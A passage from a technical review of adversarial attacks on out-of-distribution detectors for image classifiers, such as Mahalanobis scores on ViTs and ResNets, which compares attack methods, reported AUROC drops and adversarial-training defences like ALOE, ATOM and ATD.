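The attack leaves out the detector's input preprocessing when it computes the gradient, so a fully adaptive attack might lower the AUROC further. The attack's success without accounting for preprocessing also counts against Lee and colleagues' explanation for their detector's robustness. This evidence is limited, though, because Chen and colleagues tuned the preprocessing strength over a range that included zero and don't report the values they chose.

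### Attacking a much stronger detector

A detector with a clean AUROC of 71% is weak even before it is attacked. In 2022 Fort attacked one of the best detectors of the time, the Mahalanobis score computed from the final features of a ViT-L/16. This large vision transformer was pretrained on a large image collection and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The detector's clean AUROC was 97.98% with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data.

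The attack lowered the score of a CIFAR-10 airplane from about 2,800, which is typical of OOD pictures, to about 600. CIFAR-100 pictures typically score around 1,000, so the altered airplane scored as more typical of the training data than most pictures from the training classes. In the other direction, the attack raised the score of a CIFAR-100 crab from about 1,000 to about 2,800. The value of 0.0001 that Fort gives for these demonstrations is the size of one step, so the total change was larger.

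For the main measurements, Fort attacked 128 CIFAR-10 images with 30 signed-gradient steps of 0.0003 each and compared their scores with those of unmodified CIFAR-100 images. With a maximum pixel change of 1/255, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell to 41.33%, while that of the Relative Mahalanobis score fell much less, to 71.84%. The AUROC of the top softmax probability fell from 94.28% to 27.48%, and that of a CLIP-based detector fell from 94.68% to below 10%.

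The next table shows the AUROC for the two distance scores, and each entry gives the values before the attack and at 1/255. The attack altered only the OOD images.

| Test, with CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 against CIFAR-10, input 384 by 384 | 97.98% → 41.33% | 97.11% → 71.84% |
| ViT-L/16 against SVHN | 99.40% → 34.47% | 97.19% → 43.22% |
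| ViT-L/16 against CIFAR-10, input 224 by 224 | 97.72% → 56.14% | 96.92% → 69.82% |
| Second network against CIFAR-10, input 224 by 224 | 96.95% → 54.94% | 97.09% → 68.53% |
| Average of those two networks | 97.91% → 68.67% | 97.69% → 78.64% |
| ViT-L/16 against CIFAR-10, changes confined to 32 by 32 pixels | 97.98% → 93.11% | 97.11% → 90.13% |

Without an attack, images of house numbers are easier to detect than CIFAR-10 images, but the attack disguised them at least as well. Fort calls this weak evidence that far-OOD inputs may be more susceptible. A large gap between the scores of unaltered in-distribution and OOD images gave no protection here. The relative score's advantage also shrank from 30 percentage points to 9.

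### Why the relative score might be harder to lower

Fort links the advantage to the relative score's greater stability in earlier work. The algebra suggests a more specific reason. If an engineer computes both covariance matrices from the same training pictures, the background covariance equals the shared class covariance plus the spread of the class means:

$$\Sigma_0 = \Sigma + \sum_c \frac{N_c}{N}(\mu_c - \mu_0)(\mu_c - \mu_0)^\top$$

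If we rescale the features so that $\Sigma$ becomes the identity matrix, the means of the $K$ classes differ along at most $K-1$ directions. In every direction perpendicular to those, the distance to a class equals the distance to the background, so the subtraction cancels them. For CIFAR-100, the relative score therefore depends on at most 99 directions, although a ViT-L/16 has 1,024 features.

An attacker can lower the plain score by moving the features towards the training data in any of the 1,024 directions. In at least 925 of them, this movement doesn't change the relative score. The relative score therefore ignores anything unusual in those directions, which also helps explain why it did slightly worse on unmodified images of house numbers.

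But depending on few directions does not make a score robust. The softmax probabilities of a 100-class network also depend on at most 99 directions in the final features, and the top softmax probability lost more than either distance score. An attacker can evidently move features far along the directions that separate the classes. The algebra explains why some changes that work against the plain score fail against the relative one, but it gives no reason to think other changes would fail.

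### Averaging two detectors

Fort's ensemble averaged the scores of the ViT-L/16 and a second network that combines a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer. The attack followed the gradient of this average, so it was adapted to the ensemble. It lowered the AUROC of the relative score from 97.69% to 78.64%. Fort prints this drop as 9.05 percentage points, but it is 19.05, so the misprint makes the ensemble look about twice as robust as it was. The correct drop is still smaller than the 27.10 and 28.56 points that the two networks lost separately.

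Averaging the scores of two networks can make the attack harder, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the networks' gradients have independent entries that follow the same bell curve centered on zero. Averaging two independent entries reduces their typical size by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so by the first-order estimate the attacker can move the average score only about 71% as far as either score alone, and needs about 41% more budget to move it as far. With $N$ such networks, the required budget grows by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, so an attack on a hundred networks would need only ten times the budget.

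Real networks trained on the same pictures may have partly aligned gradients, which would reduce the benefit of an ensemble. The ensemble helps in Fort's tests, but the AUROC is still only 79% after changes of one brightness level, far below the 98% on unmodified pictures.

### The effect of resolution

In most of Fort's tests, the attacker altered the enlarged CIFAR image. In a separate test, the attacker could change only the original 32×32-pixel image. Fort computed the gradient through the enlargement step and applied the same limit of 1/255 per value.

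The attack was far weaker when the attacker could alter only the small picture, before it was enlarged. The Mahalanobis score kept an AUROC of 93.11%, compared with 41.33% when the attacker could alter the enlarged picture. If the enlargement only interpolates between neighbouring pixels, any allowed change to the small picture becomes an allowed change to the large one, so an attacker on the large picture has all the same options and many more. The difference of 52 points shows that the network's features respond strongly to fine patterns that no enlarged CIFAR picture would contain.

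The relative score also lost its advantage, keeping 90.13%, slightly less than the plain score. This test used only 32 pictures, too few to show which score is better at low resolution but enough to show that the 30-point advantage doesn't hold there.

The relevant figure depends on what the attacker can submit. If a system accepts only small files and enlarges them itself, the attacker can't add fine detail, so the low-resolution result applies. An attacker who supplies a full-size photograph controls every value the network receives. But low resolution doesn't reliably protect a detector. The DenseNets of Chen and colleagues took 32-by-32 pictures, and their CIFAR-10 detector's performance still fell from 88.53% to 32.54% at 1/255. Part of the difference comes from attacking both kinds of input, but the small networks may also have been easier to manipulate.

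### Can an attacker choose any score?

The attack lowered the Mahalanobis score of Fort's airplane image from about 2,800 to about 600. Because the score is continuous, the attacker could also have stopped at almost any value in between, including 1,000, which would have looked entirely ordinary to someone reading the scores.

The results for whole sets of pictures are less extreme. Even in the main test, attacked pictures still scored higher than in-distribution ones in 41% of pairs, and the low-resolution attack left most OOD pictures with recognizably high scores. The budget and the resolution determine how much of the score range an attacker can reach.

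In *An Algorithm for Out-Of-Distribution Attack to Neural Network Encoder*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker could control the exact value of the Mahalanobis score. They used detectors on ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a plain average over the layers instead of fitted weights. For each test image, they altered random noise to search for an image with the same OOD score. The AUROC was 50.0% on both datasets, which is a complete success for the attacker because the aim was to copy the distribution of in-distribution scores. An AUROC near zero would have meant that the noise images had suspiciously low scores.

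The preprocessing didn't help the detector, whose AUROC stayed at 50.0%. Liang and colleagues also ran a version of the attack that copied the features of unprocessed pictures. Against this version, the preprocessing lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 46.7% to 17.9%, because it reduced the distances of the noise images. Lee and colleagues, in contrast, had reported that the preprocessing improved detection.

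Liang and colleagues also ran the score-matching attack on the Gram-matrix detector, using 500 pictures from each dataset, and again got 50.0%. The higher-order matrices caused numerical errors during backpropagation, so they limited the order to five and rewrote the root with logarithms. They conclude that an attacker can manipulate the Gram score "arbitrarily". This goes somewhat further than their test, because they matched scores that real pictures already had and did not try values outside that range.

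They also allowed a much larger total change, up to 10 in straight-line distance, while a limit of 1/255 on each of 3,072 values allows at most 0.22. A change of 10 spread evenly would alter every value by about 46 brightness levels. Noise altered that much still looks like noise, so the images remain plainly OOD. But the result doesn't show that an attacker could match scores as precisely with an invisible change to a photograph.

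### How far to trust the relative score's advantage

The main problem is that the experiment can't show whether the ranking holds for other networks and other attacks, and a larger sample wouldn't change that. Fort's near-OOD comparisons used only two networks. The sample of 128 pictures is also small, but the standard error of each AUROC in the main comparison is at most about 4.5 percentage points, much less than the 30-point gap between the plain and relative scores. Chance could account for the 9-point gap on SVHN.

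The attack is the weaker part of the evidence. Fort chose the step size arbitrarily and did not project the images back within a budget. Thirty steps of 0.0003 can change a pixel value by up to 0.009, or about 2.3/255, so Fort interpolated each image's score between steps to get the result at 1/255. If at least one pixel value moves in the same direction at every step, the largest change reaches 1/255 after about 13 steps. Pixel values whose gradient changed sign before then have moved less, which leaves part of the budget unused. A projected attack could use the rest by continuing within the limit, and it could also restart from several random points.

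A stronger attack could therefore lower both AUROCs, and these figures don't show which would fall further. The advantage is smaller on SVHN and absent at low resolution, which suggests that it depends on the test conditions. It is reasonable to expect a stronger attack to narrow the gap, though not necessarily to close it. Running PGD with projection, many steps and several starting points separately against each score would test this.

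The relative score has an AUROC of 43% on attacked house numbers, which is worse than chance. That is hard to reconcile with the 2024 survey *Out-of-Distribution Data*, which relies on Fort's results to present the score as a robust detector.

Newer experiments support the wider finding that these detectors are vulnerable. In 2026 Stoica and colleagues ran 40-step attacks on fDBD, a score that estimates how far a picture's features are from the classifier's decision boundaries. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, disguising OOD pictures as in-distribution reduced fDBD's AUROC to 69.51% at 2/255, 43.52% at 4/255 and 17.86% at 8/255. Making in-distribution pictures look OOD was somewhat less effective, reducing it to 76.23%, 58.89% and 35.54% at the same budgets. The top softmax probability did worse than fDBD at every budget and in both directions. This matches the order Fort found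 between softmax and distance scores, but it isn't evidence about the relative score.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports that adding a small distance penalty to an attack on a CIFAR-10 network cut the Mahalanobis score's detection rate from 100% to 0%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also attacked the relative Mahalanobis score on networks trained to resist such attacks.

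## Attacks that match several layers or keep the predicted label

Fort's 2022 attacks aimed only to change the OOD score. An attacker who wants a system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign has to change the label while keeping the score below the threshold. If the detector uses many layers, the attacker has to keep the features ordinary at all of them.

Some researchers expect checking several layers to protect the system. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) cites the good results of a multi-layer Mahalanobis detector as support for the idea that methods using internal activations are "inherently more robust". But the attacks in those tests targeted only the classifier and were not designed to keep the features similar to those of in-distribution inputs.

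### Changing the label while keeping the score low

The obvious method is to add the two aims together. With a target label $t$ and a weight $w$, the attacker minimizes

$$L_{\text{class}}(x+\delta,\, t) + w\,S(x+\delta)$$

where the first term is low when the classifier assigns the label $t$.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explained why minimizing a weighted sum of the label loss and the detector score often fails. The attacker doesn't know the right weight in advance, and it can change during the attack. The attack may waste part of its budget lowering a score that is already well below the threshold while the image still has its original label. The two gradients also often point in nearly opposite directions, so a step that helps with the label undoes progress on the score.

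Their attack adjusts the input until the classifier gives the intended label, then lowers the OOD score, returning to the label whenever a step loses it. It also removes the part of each step that would affect the other aim. Suppose a step along (1, 0) lowers the classification loss fastest, and a step along (−0.8, 0.6) lowers the OOD score fastest. The first step would also raise the score, at 80% of the fastest possible rate. Subtracting the part of (1, 0) that lies along (−0.8, 0.6) leaves (0.36, 0.48). A small step in that direction still lowers the loss but hardly changes the score.

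Bryniarski and colleagues used this method to defeat four previously unbroken detectors, cutting the classifiers' accuracy to 0% while the detectors did worse than chance. One of the four compares a picture's internal activations with stored patterns. Its designers had reported that only 2% of attacks succeeded at a 5% false alarm rate, but the new attack succeeded every time with the same budget. Even at a 50% false alarm rate, it succeeded on 93% of pictures, compared with about 51% for a version without the subtraction.

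A fixed weight can also be enough if the attacker chooses it well. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *TriScore*, built a detector from an energy score, a measure of how easily the label could change, and a measure of how much the prediction shifts after a flip or a crop. They then attacked it on four ImageNet networks with 40 PGD steps at 4/255, scaling the two gradients to the same length before adding them. The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier got wrong and the detector accepted, at a 5% false alarm rate.

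| Network | Detector weight 0 (classifier-only attack) | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

At a weight above 1, the detector's gradient can outweigh the classifier's when the two conflict, and the attack mostly stops changing labels. The success rates at a weight of 4 are close to the classifiers' error rates before any attack, which were 24%, 15%, 20% and 19%. Testing only weights of 2 or more would have made this detector look robust.

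The same pictures got past five simpler detectors at least 99% of the time. Those detectors use the logits or the gradients of the output, so this isn't evidence about distance scores.

### Why matching one layer can fail at another

Kaya, Zafar and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors*, attacked one layer of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 at a time and ran detectors on the other layers. Each detector tests whether the features of a set of pictures follow the same distribution as those of natural pictures. When the attack matched the natural features at layer 5, the detector there caught only 3% of sets of 100 pictures, but the detector at layer 14 still caught all of them. When the attack matched the last feature layer, detectors at the layers up to the 14th still caught 80% to 100% of the sets.

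The likely reason is that two pictures can be close at one layer and far apart at another. For each of a set of ship pictures, Kaya and colleagues ranked horse pictures by their distance from it at each layer. The rankings at layers 2 and 5 agreed well, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but the correlation between layers 2 and 14 was only 0.16. Sabour and colleagues' 2016 attack copies the features of a single guide picture, so a ship picture that has moved close to a horse picture at layer 14 may still be far from it at layer 2. When Kaya and colleagues applied this attack to all layers at once, the detectors still caught 78% of the sets on average.

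A detector can also check the layers against each other. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on ordinary pictures to reconstruct earlier features from the last ones. A large reconstruction error suggests the layers don't match. To justify the design, they measured how the difference between original and altered pictures grew from layer to layer. The growth exceeded its normal range at some layer for 88% of attacked pictures but only 4% of harmlessly altered ones. An attacker who matches only the last layer may therefore leave a detectable mismatch with the earlier ones.

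### Making a whole set of pictures look natural

Kaya and colleagues' answer was the *statistical indistinguishability attack*. It alters a batch of pictures together so that their features follow the natural distribution at every layer. To compare two sets, it uses the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). This starts from a similarity between two pictures, which is 1 when their features at layer $l$ are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

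$$k_l(u,v) = \exp\Big(-\frac{\|\phi_l(u)-\phi_l(v)\|^2}{2\sigma_l^2}\Big)$$

The constant $\sigma_l$ sets how quickly the similarity falls. If $g$ and $g'$ are random natural pictures and $a$ and $a'$ are random altered ones, then

$$\text{MMD}_l^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k_l(g,g') + \mathbb{E}\,k_l(a,a') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k_l(g,a)$$

The squared MMD is zero when the two sets have the same feature distribution, but having the same average is not enough. Suppose a single feature is 0 for half of the natural pictures and 2 for the rest, and an attacker gives every altered picture the value 1. Each altered picture is at the natural mean, so a Mahalanobis detector would score it as perfectly typical. With $\sigma_l = 1$, the squared MMD is still 0.57 + 1 − 1.21, or about 0.35, because the altered pictures are more alike than the natural ones.

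For starting pictures $x_1, \dots, x_m$, target labels $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and a set $G$ of natural pictures that the network assigns to the same labels, the attack minimizes

$$\gamma \sum_{l} \text{MMD}_l\big(G,\, \{x_j+\delta_j\}\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} L_{\text{class}}(x_j+\delta_j,\, t_j)$$

with PGD, within the usual budget for each picture. No altered picture has to copy a particular natural one, so it can resemble different pictures at different layers. In one example, an altered candle was closest to an orange at layer 7, a lampshade at layer 12 and a bow tie at layer 17, and bow tie was the label the attack wanted.

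Raising the weight $\gamma$ again makes the attack harder to detect but less likely to change the label. At $\gamma = 1$, the attack changed every label, but the best set-level detector of the time caught 20% of sets of 300 pictures. At 32, the attack changed 97% of labels and the detector caught 6% of sets. At 128, detection fell to 0.3%, but only 58% of labels changed.

The table compares the attack with PGD, or with unaltered images when the attack doesn't have to change a label. "Sets caught" is a detection rate, so lower values favor the attacker. The other figures are the detector's error rates at a 95% true positive rate, so higher values favor the attacker, and random guessing would give 95%.

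| Detector | Measure | PGD or unaltered pictures | Statistical indistinguishability attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-level test, most sensitive layer | Sets caught | 100% | 3% |
| Density of training features | Error rate | 40% | 95% |
| Gaussian mixture for each class | Error rate | 34% | 92% |
| Response of the logits to noise | Error rate | 56% | 88% |
| Nearest neighbours at many layers | Error rate | 83% | 90% |
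| Shift from Boeing 737 to 747 pictures | Sets caught | 100% | 0% |
| Shift from clear to snowy pictures | Sets caught | 100% | 0% |
| ReAct, with house numbers as OOD data | Error rate | 19% | 95% |

The budget was just under 8/255 for the attacks on the classifier and about 2.6/255 for the house numbers. The nearest-neighbour detector was already poor against PGD, so its small decline doesn't show that it is robust.

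The table's only OOD detector is ReAct, which caps unusually high activations and then computes an energy score rather than a distance score. The method here most similar to the Mahalanobis score is the Gaussian mixture, which also fits bell curves to the features of each class. Set-level detectors can recover if they get enough pictures. With 2,000 altered pictures, half for tuning and half for testing, the best one caught the attack 78% of the time. Few operators would have that many altered pictures or know that they all came from an attacker.

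### Large changes that keep the label

The attacks above make small changes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), Ali Borji studied the reverse, in which the attacker changes a picture so much that people no longer recognize it while the classifier keeps its original, correct label. Borji had introduced the attack in 2022, in a paper with the same main title. It minimizes the classification loss for the true label $y$ but requires the total change to be *at least* a distance $\rho$:

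$$\min_{x'} \; L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + w\,S_{\text{Maha}}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_2 \ge \rho$$

The basic version has $w=0$ and ignores the detector. A change of 12 in a CIFAR picture is equivalent to moving every colour value by about 55 of the 255 brightness levels. Five volunteers recognized 85% of the unaltered pictures and 9% of those with a change of 12. The ResNet-18 classifier still labelled all the altered pictures correctly with almost complete confidence, but a detector should flag them.

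At a 5% false alarm rate, the softmax and energy scores flagged none of the pictures from the basic attack, as expected, since the attack raises confidence. The Mahalanobis score flagged all of them, compared with only 70% of house numbers, which are ordinary OOD data.

That result is less reassuring than it looks, because the score also flagged every picture with a change of just 1, a size at which the volunteers still recognized 88% of the pictures. The score evidently depended on the pattern of the attack rather than on whether people could recognize the picture.

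Adding a small distance penalty removed this advantage completely. The next table gives results for a change of about 12.

| Penalty weight $w$ | Pictures that kept their label | Flagged by Mahalanobis | Flagged by a Mahalanobis detector fitted on separate data | Flagged by softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
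| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

A tiny weight is probably enough because the classifier already gives the label a probability close to one, so the gradient of its loss is close to zero and the penalty determines the direction. The two aims also conflict less than in Bryniarski and colleagues' task, because moving the features towards the average of the original class both lowers the distance and helps keep the label.

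Borji then tested other detectors on the same network. One used a separate covariance matrix for each class, another used features from an earlier layer, and a third measured cosine similarity to the nearest training images.

| Attack | Final layer, shared covariance | Final layer, covariance per class | Earlier layer, shared covariance | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance penalty | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
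| Penalty on the final layer | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Penalty on both layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 22% in the middle row fits Kaya and colleagues' finding that matching one layer can leave traces at another. Penalizing both layers removed the traces, and every picture still kept its label. Borji concludes that feature-distance detection in general has this weakness. This is too broad. The nearest-neighbour detector flagged none of the pictures even before the attack adapted, so the test can't show how an adaptive attack would affect it.

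The network also matters. On a small vision transformer, the Mahalanobis score flagged only 43% of pictures from the basic attack at a change of about 12, and a weight of 0.001 reduced this to 0% while every picture kept its label. The same weight reduced detection from 100% to 0% on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that classified 45% of PGD-attacked pictures correctly, and again every picture kept its label.

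Borji's results are narrow in scope. The changes are plainly visible, so the experiments don't measure what an attack can achieve with a small perturbation budget. With only five volunteers, the recognition rates are imprecise. The ImageNet-scale tests used only ten ImageNet classes, and the results Borji lists for them don't include the distance penalty.

### A threshold set on the wrong pictures

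The 0% in the table above for the detector with a covariance matrix per class comes from a threshold set on held-out pictures. Borji had first set the threshold on the same pictures that supplied the detector's means and covariances. With that threshold, the detector seemed to resist the adaptive attack because it flagged every picture at every penalty weight, but it also flagged 77% of new, unaltered pictures.

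Covariance estimates fit their own data too closely, and the effect can be large. Suppose 512 features follow a Gaussian distribution and their covariance is estimated from 5,000 images of one class, the number per class in CIFAR-10's training set. The squared Mahalanobis distances of those images average exactly 512, but those of new images average about 571. A threshold that flags 5% of the original images is about 562, so it flags more than half of the new ones.

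A poorly calibrated detector can also miss attacks. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) combined Mahalanobis distances from five layers to detect attacked images. The detector's AUROC was 100% in a pilot with 100 images per category, but it caught none of the attacked images in the test set. The paper attributes this failure to the greater variety of the test images, which shifted the distances and made the threshold meaningless.

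### Knowing the network and knowing the detector

Borji concludes from the detector fitted on separate data that an attacker only needs to know that a feature-distance detector is in use, not its parameters. But the attacker also needs the network. Both detectors in that test used features from the same ResNet-18, and two large samples of similar pictures give similar feature means and covariances, so keeping those statistics secret gave no protection. Kaya and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the MMD test with a trained classifier, which caught at most 6% of sets of 300 altered pictures, compared with 7% for the MMD test that the attack had targeted.

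Attacks are much weaker when the attacker has to work with a different network. Kaya and colleagues made pictures for one ResNet-50 and tried them on another. The attack changed 46% of labels, down from 97%, and the detector at the most sensitive layer caught 84% of sets of 100 pictures, up from 3%. On a VGG-16 network, the attack changed 24% of labels and the detector caught 89% of sets. In both cases, the detector caught 100% of sets of PGD pictures that changed labels at a similar rate.

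Large changes that keep the label transfer even less well on complex pictures. Averaged over pairs of networks, about 97% of Borji's handwritten digits kept their label on another network, compared with 36% of CIFAR-10 pictures. On ImageNet, only about 10% of pictures made for a ResNet-152 kept their label on a VGG-16, and none did after the largest changes. *A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with 1,000 ImageNet pictures. With changes of up to 80 brightness levels, 65% to 91% of the pictures, depending on the method, kept their label on the network the attack used, but fewer than 5% did on three others.

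These figures come from particular pairs of networks, and attacks built on a different source network might transfer better. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 3,540 ordered pairs from 60 detectors of faked images. Attacks transferred better when the two detectors shared an architecture or training data. According to the paper, a low success rate from one source, or even an average over many, can hide weaknesses that another source would expose. This applies to any test of transfer, although the paper did not study OOD detectors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also report that a network they trained to withstand attacks on its OOD score resisted transferred attacks.

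### Searching through ordinary changes to a picture

An attacker without access to the network can still search for adversarial inputs if the system returns its scores. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) did this without gradients or noise-like changes. They described each change by a short list of numbers $z$. In one version, five numbers control a picture's rotation, shift, scaling and shear. In another, four control its brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. A third feeds 64 numbers to an image generator trained on the OOD data, which produces new pictures of the same kind.

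If $h(z)$ is the resulting picture, the search draws samples from

$$p(z) \propto \exp\big(-S(h(z))/T\big)$$

so pictures with low OOD scores come up more often. The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the search favours them. At each step, the search proposes a small random change to $z$ and always accepts it if the score falls. If the score rises, it accepts the change only with some probability, which helps it to escape from dead ends. Yoon and colleagues ran 2,000 steps per search and kept the picture with the lowest score.

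The next table gives AUROCs for three of their detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. "Outlier exposure" trains a classifier to be less confident on example outliers. CSI combines several scores from a network that learned its features without labels.

| Detector and OOD data | Unaltered | Pixel changes up to about 2.6/255 | Rotation, shift, scaling and shear | Colour | Generated pictures |
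|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis ensemble, SVHN | 99.3% | 58.1% | 74.7% | 48.4% | 16.9% |
| Mahalanobis ensemble, CelebA | 79.6% | 3.5% | 39.4% | 6.4% | 4.6% |
| Outlier exposure, SVHN | 99.7% | 56.6% | 75.1% | 95.3% | 62.0% |
| Outlier exposure, CelebA | 99.2% | 59.3% | 67.8% | 91.6% | 73.6% |
| CSI, SVHN | 99.8% | 63.0% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 89.3% |
| CSI, CelebA | 89.0% | 46.3% | 89.2% | 85.5% | 48.4% |

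All three detectors look nearly perfect on unaltered SVHN pictures of house numbers, but they differ greatly under the search. The Mahalanobis ensemble had the lowest AUROC under colour changes of any detector that did well on the unaltered pictures, and it confidently accepted pink and cyan ones. It did this badly even though Yoon and colleagues had fitted its layer weights on 1,000 SVHN pictures. CSI did much better, probably because its training had included similar transformations.

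Each figure for altered pictures describes the worst case from a long search, so it doesn't predict how often an ordinary photograph will fool the detector. The generator also sometimes produced noise instead of realistic pictures. Even so, changing the hue of a house number doesn't change what the picture shows, and such changes are closer to what a camera might record than calculated pixel noise is. A detector built to withstand small pixel changes can still be vulnerable to these alterations. GOOD, one such detector, fell from 94.3% to 56.5% on SVHN when the search could rotate, shift, scale and shear the pictures.

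Yoon and colleagues then tested whether the pictures that fooled one detector also fooled others. The Mahalanobis ensemble accepted many worst cases from searches against other detectors, so an attacker could fool it without querying it. Failures transferred more easily between detectors of similar design, such as two classifiers trained on example outliers. Outlier exposure and CSI, which work very differently, detected each other's worst cases. Running both would stop an attacker who had searched against only one, but an attacker who could query both could search for pictures that lower both scores at once.

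## Training networks to resist attacks on the detector

Most of the detectors attacked so far ran on networks trained only on ordinary pictures. An engineer can instead retrain the network so that small changes to the pixels have less effect on it. The usual method is *adversarial training*, which minimizes the loss on the worst allowed version of each training picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\; \max_{\delta \in B(x,\varepsilon)} L_{\text{class}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

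Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $f_\theta$ for its softmax output. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images PGD found. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven backward passes instead of one.

### Why a robust classifier is not enough

The formula above uses only in-distribution pictures and their labels, so it does not directly train the network's response to out-of-distribution pictures, such as one of a mailbox. In 2022 Azizmalayeri and colleagues tested OSAD, a defence that adds denoising layers to an adversarially trained classifier. OSAD's designers had tested it only against attacks on the classifier. An attack on the predicted label cut the classifier's accuracy to 41.9% but left the detector's AUROC at 81.3%. An attack on the OOD score left the accuracy at 77.7% but cut the AUROC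 to 54.4%.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues illustrate the problem with points in a plane. Two squares contain the in-distribution classes and two others contain outliers, spaced so that a perfectly robust detector exists. A small network trained against attacks on the in-distribution points resisted attacks that raise the score but not attacks that lower it. Training against attacks on the outliers had the opposite result. Only a network trained against both kinds of attack resisted both.

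The results on real images are less clear-cut. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data, TRADES, a form of adversarial training that uses no outliers, had AUROCs of 57% and 59% under the two one-sided attacks. ALOE, which trains on attacked outliers, had only 51% and 54%. A robust classifier therefore gives the detector some protection, but a detector with an AUROC this close to 50% is of little practical use.

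### Adding attacked outliers

ALOE is the defence that Chen and colleagues proposed in 2020 alongside their attack on the Mahalanobis score. It builds on outlier exposure, but attacks both the in-distribution pictures and the example outliers during training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\max_{\delta} L_{\text{class}}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim O}\max_{\delta} L_{\text{class}}\big(f_\theta(x'+\delta), U\big)$$

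$O$ is the set of training outliers and $U$ gives every class the same probability, which is 10% each for CIFAR-10. The second term is computed on outliers altered to move the network's output as far as possible from this even split, and minimizing it trains the network to bring the output back to the even split. Chen and colleagues took the outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, and removed the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. They reported AUROC improvements of up to 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.59% on CIFAR-100 over earlier methods. Versions trained with unattacked outliers, or with no outliers, did worse.

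ATOM followed in 2021. Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it as adding an extra class for OOD inputs to the classifier and using the probability of that class as the OOD score. ATOM selects informative outliers instead of random ones and attacks some of them during training. It never attacks the in-distribution images, so it doesn't prepare the network for attacks that raise their OOD scores.

### The 2022 re-test

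Chen and colleagues demonstrated their attacks with a budget of 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argued that images perturbed by up to 8/255 still look the same to people, so they used that budget both to train the defences and to attack each detector's own score. The attacks took 10 PGD steps, except those on ATOM and on their own method, ATD, which took 100. The table gives the AUROC with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, averaged over eight OOD datasets. OpenMax is a score that recalibrates the logits to leave some probability for unknown classes.

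| Training and score | No attack | Score-raising | Score-lowering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, top softmax probability | 73.5% | 46.2% | 44.2% | 17.4% |
| Helper-based adversarial training, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE, top softmax probability | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
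| ATOM, extra class | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD, separate discriminator | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

When the attacker changed both kinds of picture, every earlier defence fell below chance. ALOE lost 56 percentage points, OSAD 58 and ATOM 92. Azizmalayeri and colleagues concluded that almost all the defences did worse than random detection, which fits these results best, since several stayed above 50% when the attacker changed only one kind of picture. The comparison may also slightly understate ALOE's robustness, because the re-test's training outliers were photographs of food, a much narrower set than Chen and colleagues had used.

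ATD, short for adversarially trained discriminator, does not use the classifier's output as a score. It removes the last layer of a network trained with a helper-based method and feeds the features to a small second network, the discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that the picture is in-distribution. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into fake features meant to fool the discriminator. The two train against each other:

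$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\log \min_{\delta} D\big(\phi(x+\delta)\big) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim O}\log\Big(1-\max_{\delta} D\big(\phi(x'+\delta)\big)\Big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\log\big(1-D(G(z))\big)$$

The first two terms use attacked versions of real in-distribution pictures and real outliers. The third uses the fake features unattacked, because attacking generated examples lowered the AUROC in a related test. The generator makes features instead of pictures because features have fewer dimensions and are easier to imitate.

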